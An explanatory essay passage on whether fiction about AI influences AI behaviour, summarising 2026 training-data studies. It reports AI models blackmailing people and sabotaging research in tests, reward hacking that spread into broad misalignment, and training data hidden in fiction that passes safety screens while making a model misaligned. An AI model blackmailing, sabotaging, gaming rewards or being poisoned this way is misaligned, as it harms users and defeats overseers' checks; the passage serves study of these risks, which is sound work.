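Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in 2018, using an American survey, that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people who were already uneasy about such weapons may have chosen to watch more of these films.

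Fiction's influence on experts is harder to measure. Good advised a film director, and Vinge was a computer scientist as well as a novelist. When the same people supply both the theories and the plots, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### Fiction as training data

Fiction may also help cause what it describes, because language models are trained on it. If a model trained on thousands of stories about deceitful computers deceives someone, the stories may have contributed to the deception. In that case, we should not credit the writers with foresight.

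Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI has this effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the training text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering text about intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data.

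Two other models read the unfiltered text plus invented documents about AIs behaving badly or well, which made up about 1% of their training data. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots. The researchers then gave every model 4,174 questions, each with a well-behaved and a misaligned answer:

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers on questions the added documents covered | Misaligned answers on other questions |
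|---|---|---|
| The usual web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Usual text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Usual text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added bad examples had a small effect, which did not extend to the other questions. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered training text contained few such situations.

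The models then all had the same further training to turn them into chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the usual text still gave misaligned answers to 34% of the questions that the documents covered, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on the usual text, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour that it already recognises.

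The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions on which guessing would have produced 50% misaligned answers. The filter also removed non-fiction about AI, so the results do not show how much of the effect came from stories.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging follow-up with the same documents about misbehaving AIs. Training on these documents made a model less aligned in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models scored similarly whether the documents were about well-behaved or misbehaving AIs.

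Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic think that older Claude models blackmailed people in tests partly because they treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as they expected an AI in such a story to behave (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). The models had probably learned that expectation mostly from science fiction, on this account. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

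The researchers tried to change these expectations with new stories about AIs that behave well. One set contained about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which the AI might set healthy boundaries or stay calm in a difficult conversation. None was specifically about blackmail. Adding them to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With a larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's principles, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

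Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain. The drop to 19% came from stories and other documents together, so it cannot all be attributed to fiction. Even if a new story reduces blackmail, that does not prove that older stories caused it, because the new story could help whatever the cause was. To test the science fiction explanation directly, researchers could remove only the fiction about AI from a model's training data and leave the non-fiction in.

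Changing a model's stated beliefs may not change what it learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in a test's scoring. After training, the model agreed with this view and defended it in debates.

The researchers hoped the documents would stop the model from becoming more generally misaligned if it later learned to reward hack. They then gave it coding problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for cheating. It became broadly misaligned anyway, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs on a scale where higher is worse. Models that had not been given the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The broad misalignment was prevented when the later training included a short instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this case.

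In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained models on documents linking reward hacking with particular ethical views, and the models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. They conclude that documents can create a new association more reliably than replace an old one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which descriptions of their intended character they had been trained on earlier. A few million tokens of pleasant stories might therefore teach a model something new without undoing what it learned from decades of science fiction.

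Text about people can also affect how a model interprets requests. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on invented documents that described the same tasks but gave the people using AI different motives. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to users in 78% of ordinary requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies.

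That copy also became less willing to trust people in a game where players could send money in the hope of getting some back. When the other player had a record of keeping the money, the copy sent an average of 8 cents out of $10 to a person, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. In another simulation, adding one such agent to groups of four ordinary ones led all 15 groups to use up a shared resource. Training on text about misaligned AI did not reproduce this pattern. An AI's view of people may therefore depend more on what it reads about its users than on stories about evil machines.

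Fiction could also help someone tamper with a model on purpose. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, mostly when the behaviour is hidden in fiction and role-play.

None of this is a good reason for novelists to stop writing about dangerous AI. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, extra text about misbehaving AIs did little harm. Developers can choose their models' training data, so they have far more control over this effect than any author has. They can add examples of AIs behaving well without removing anyone's book.
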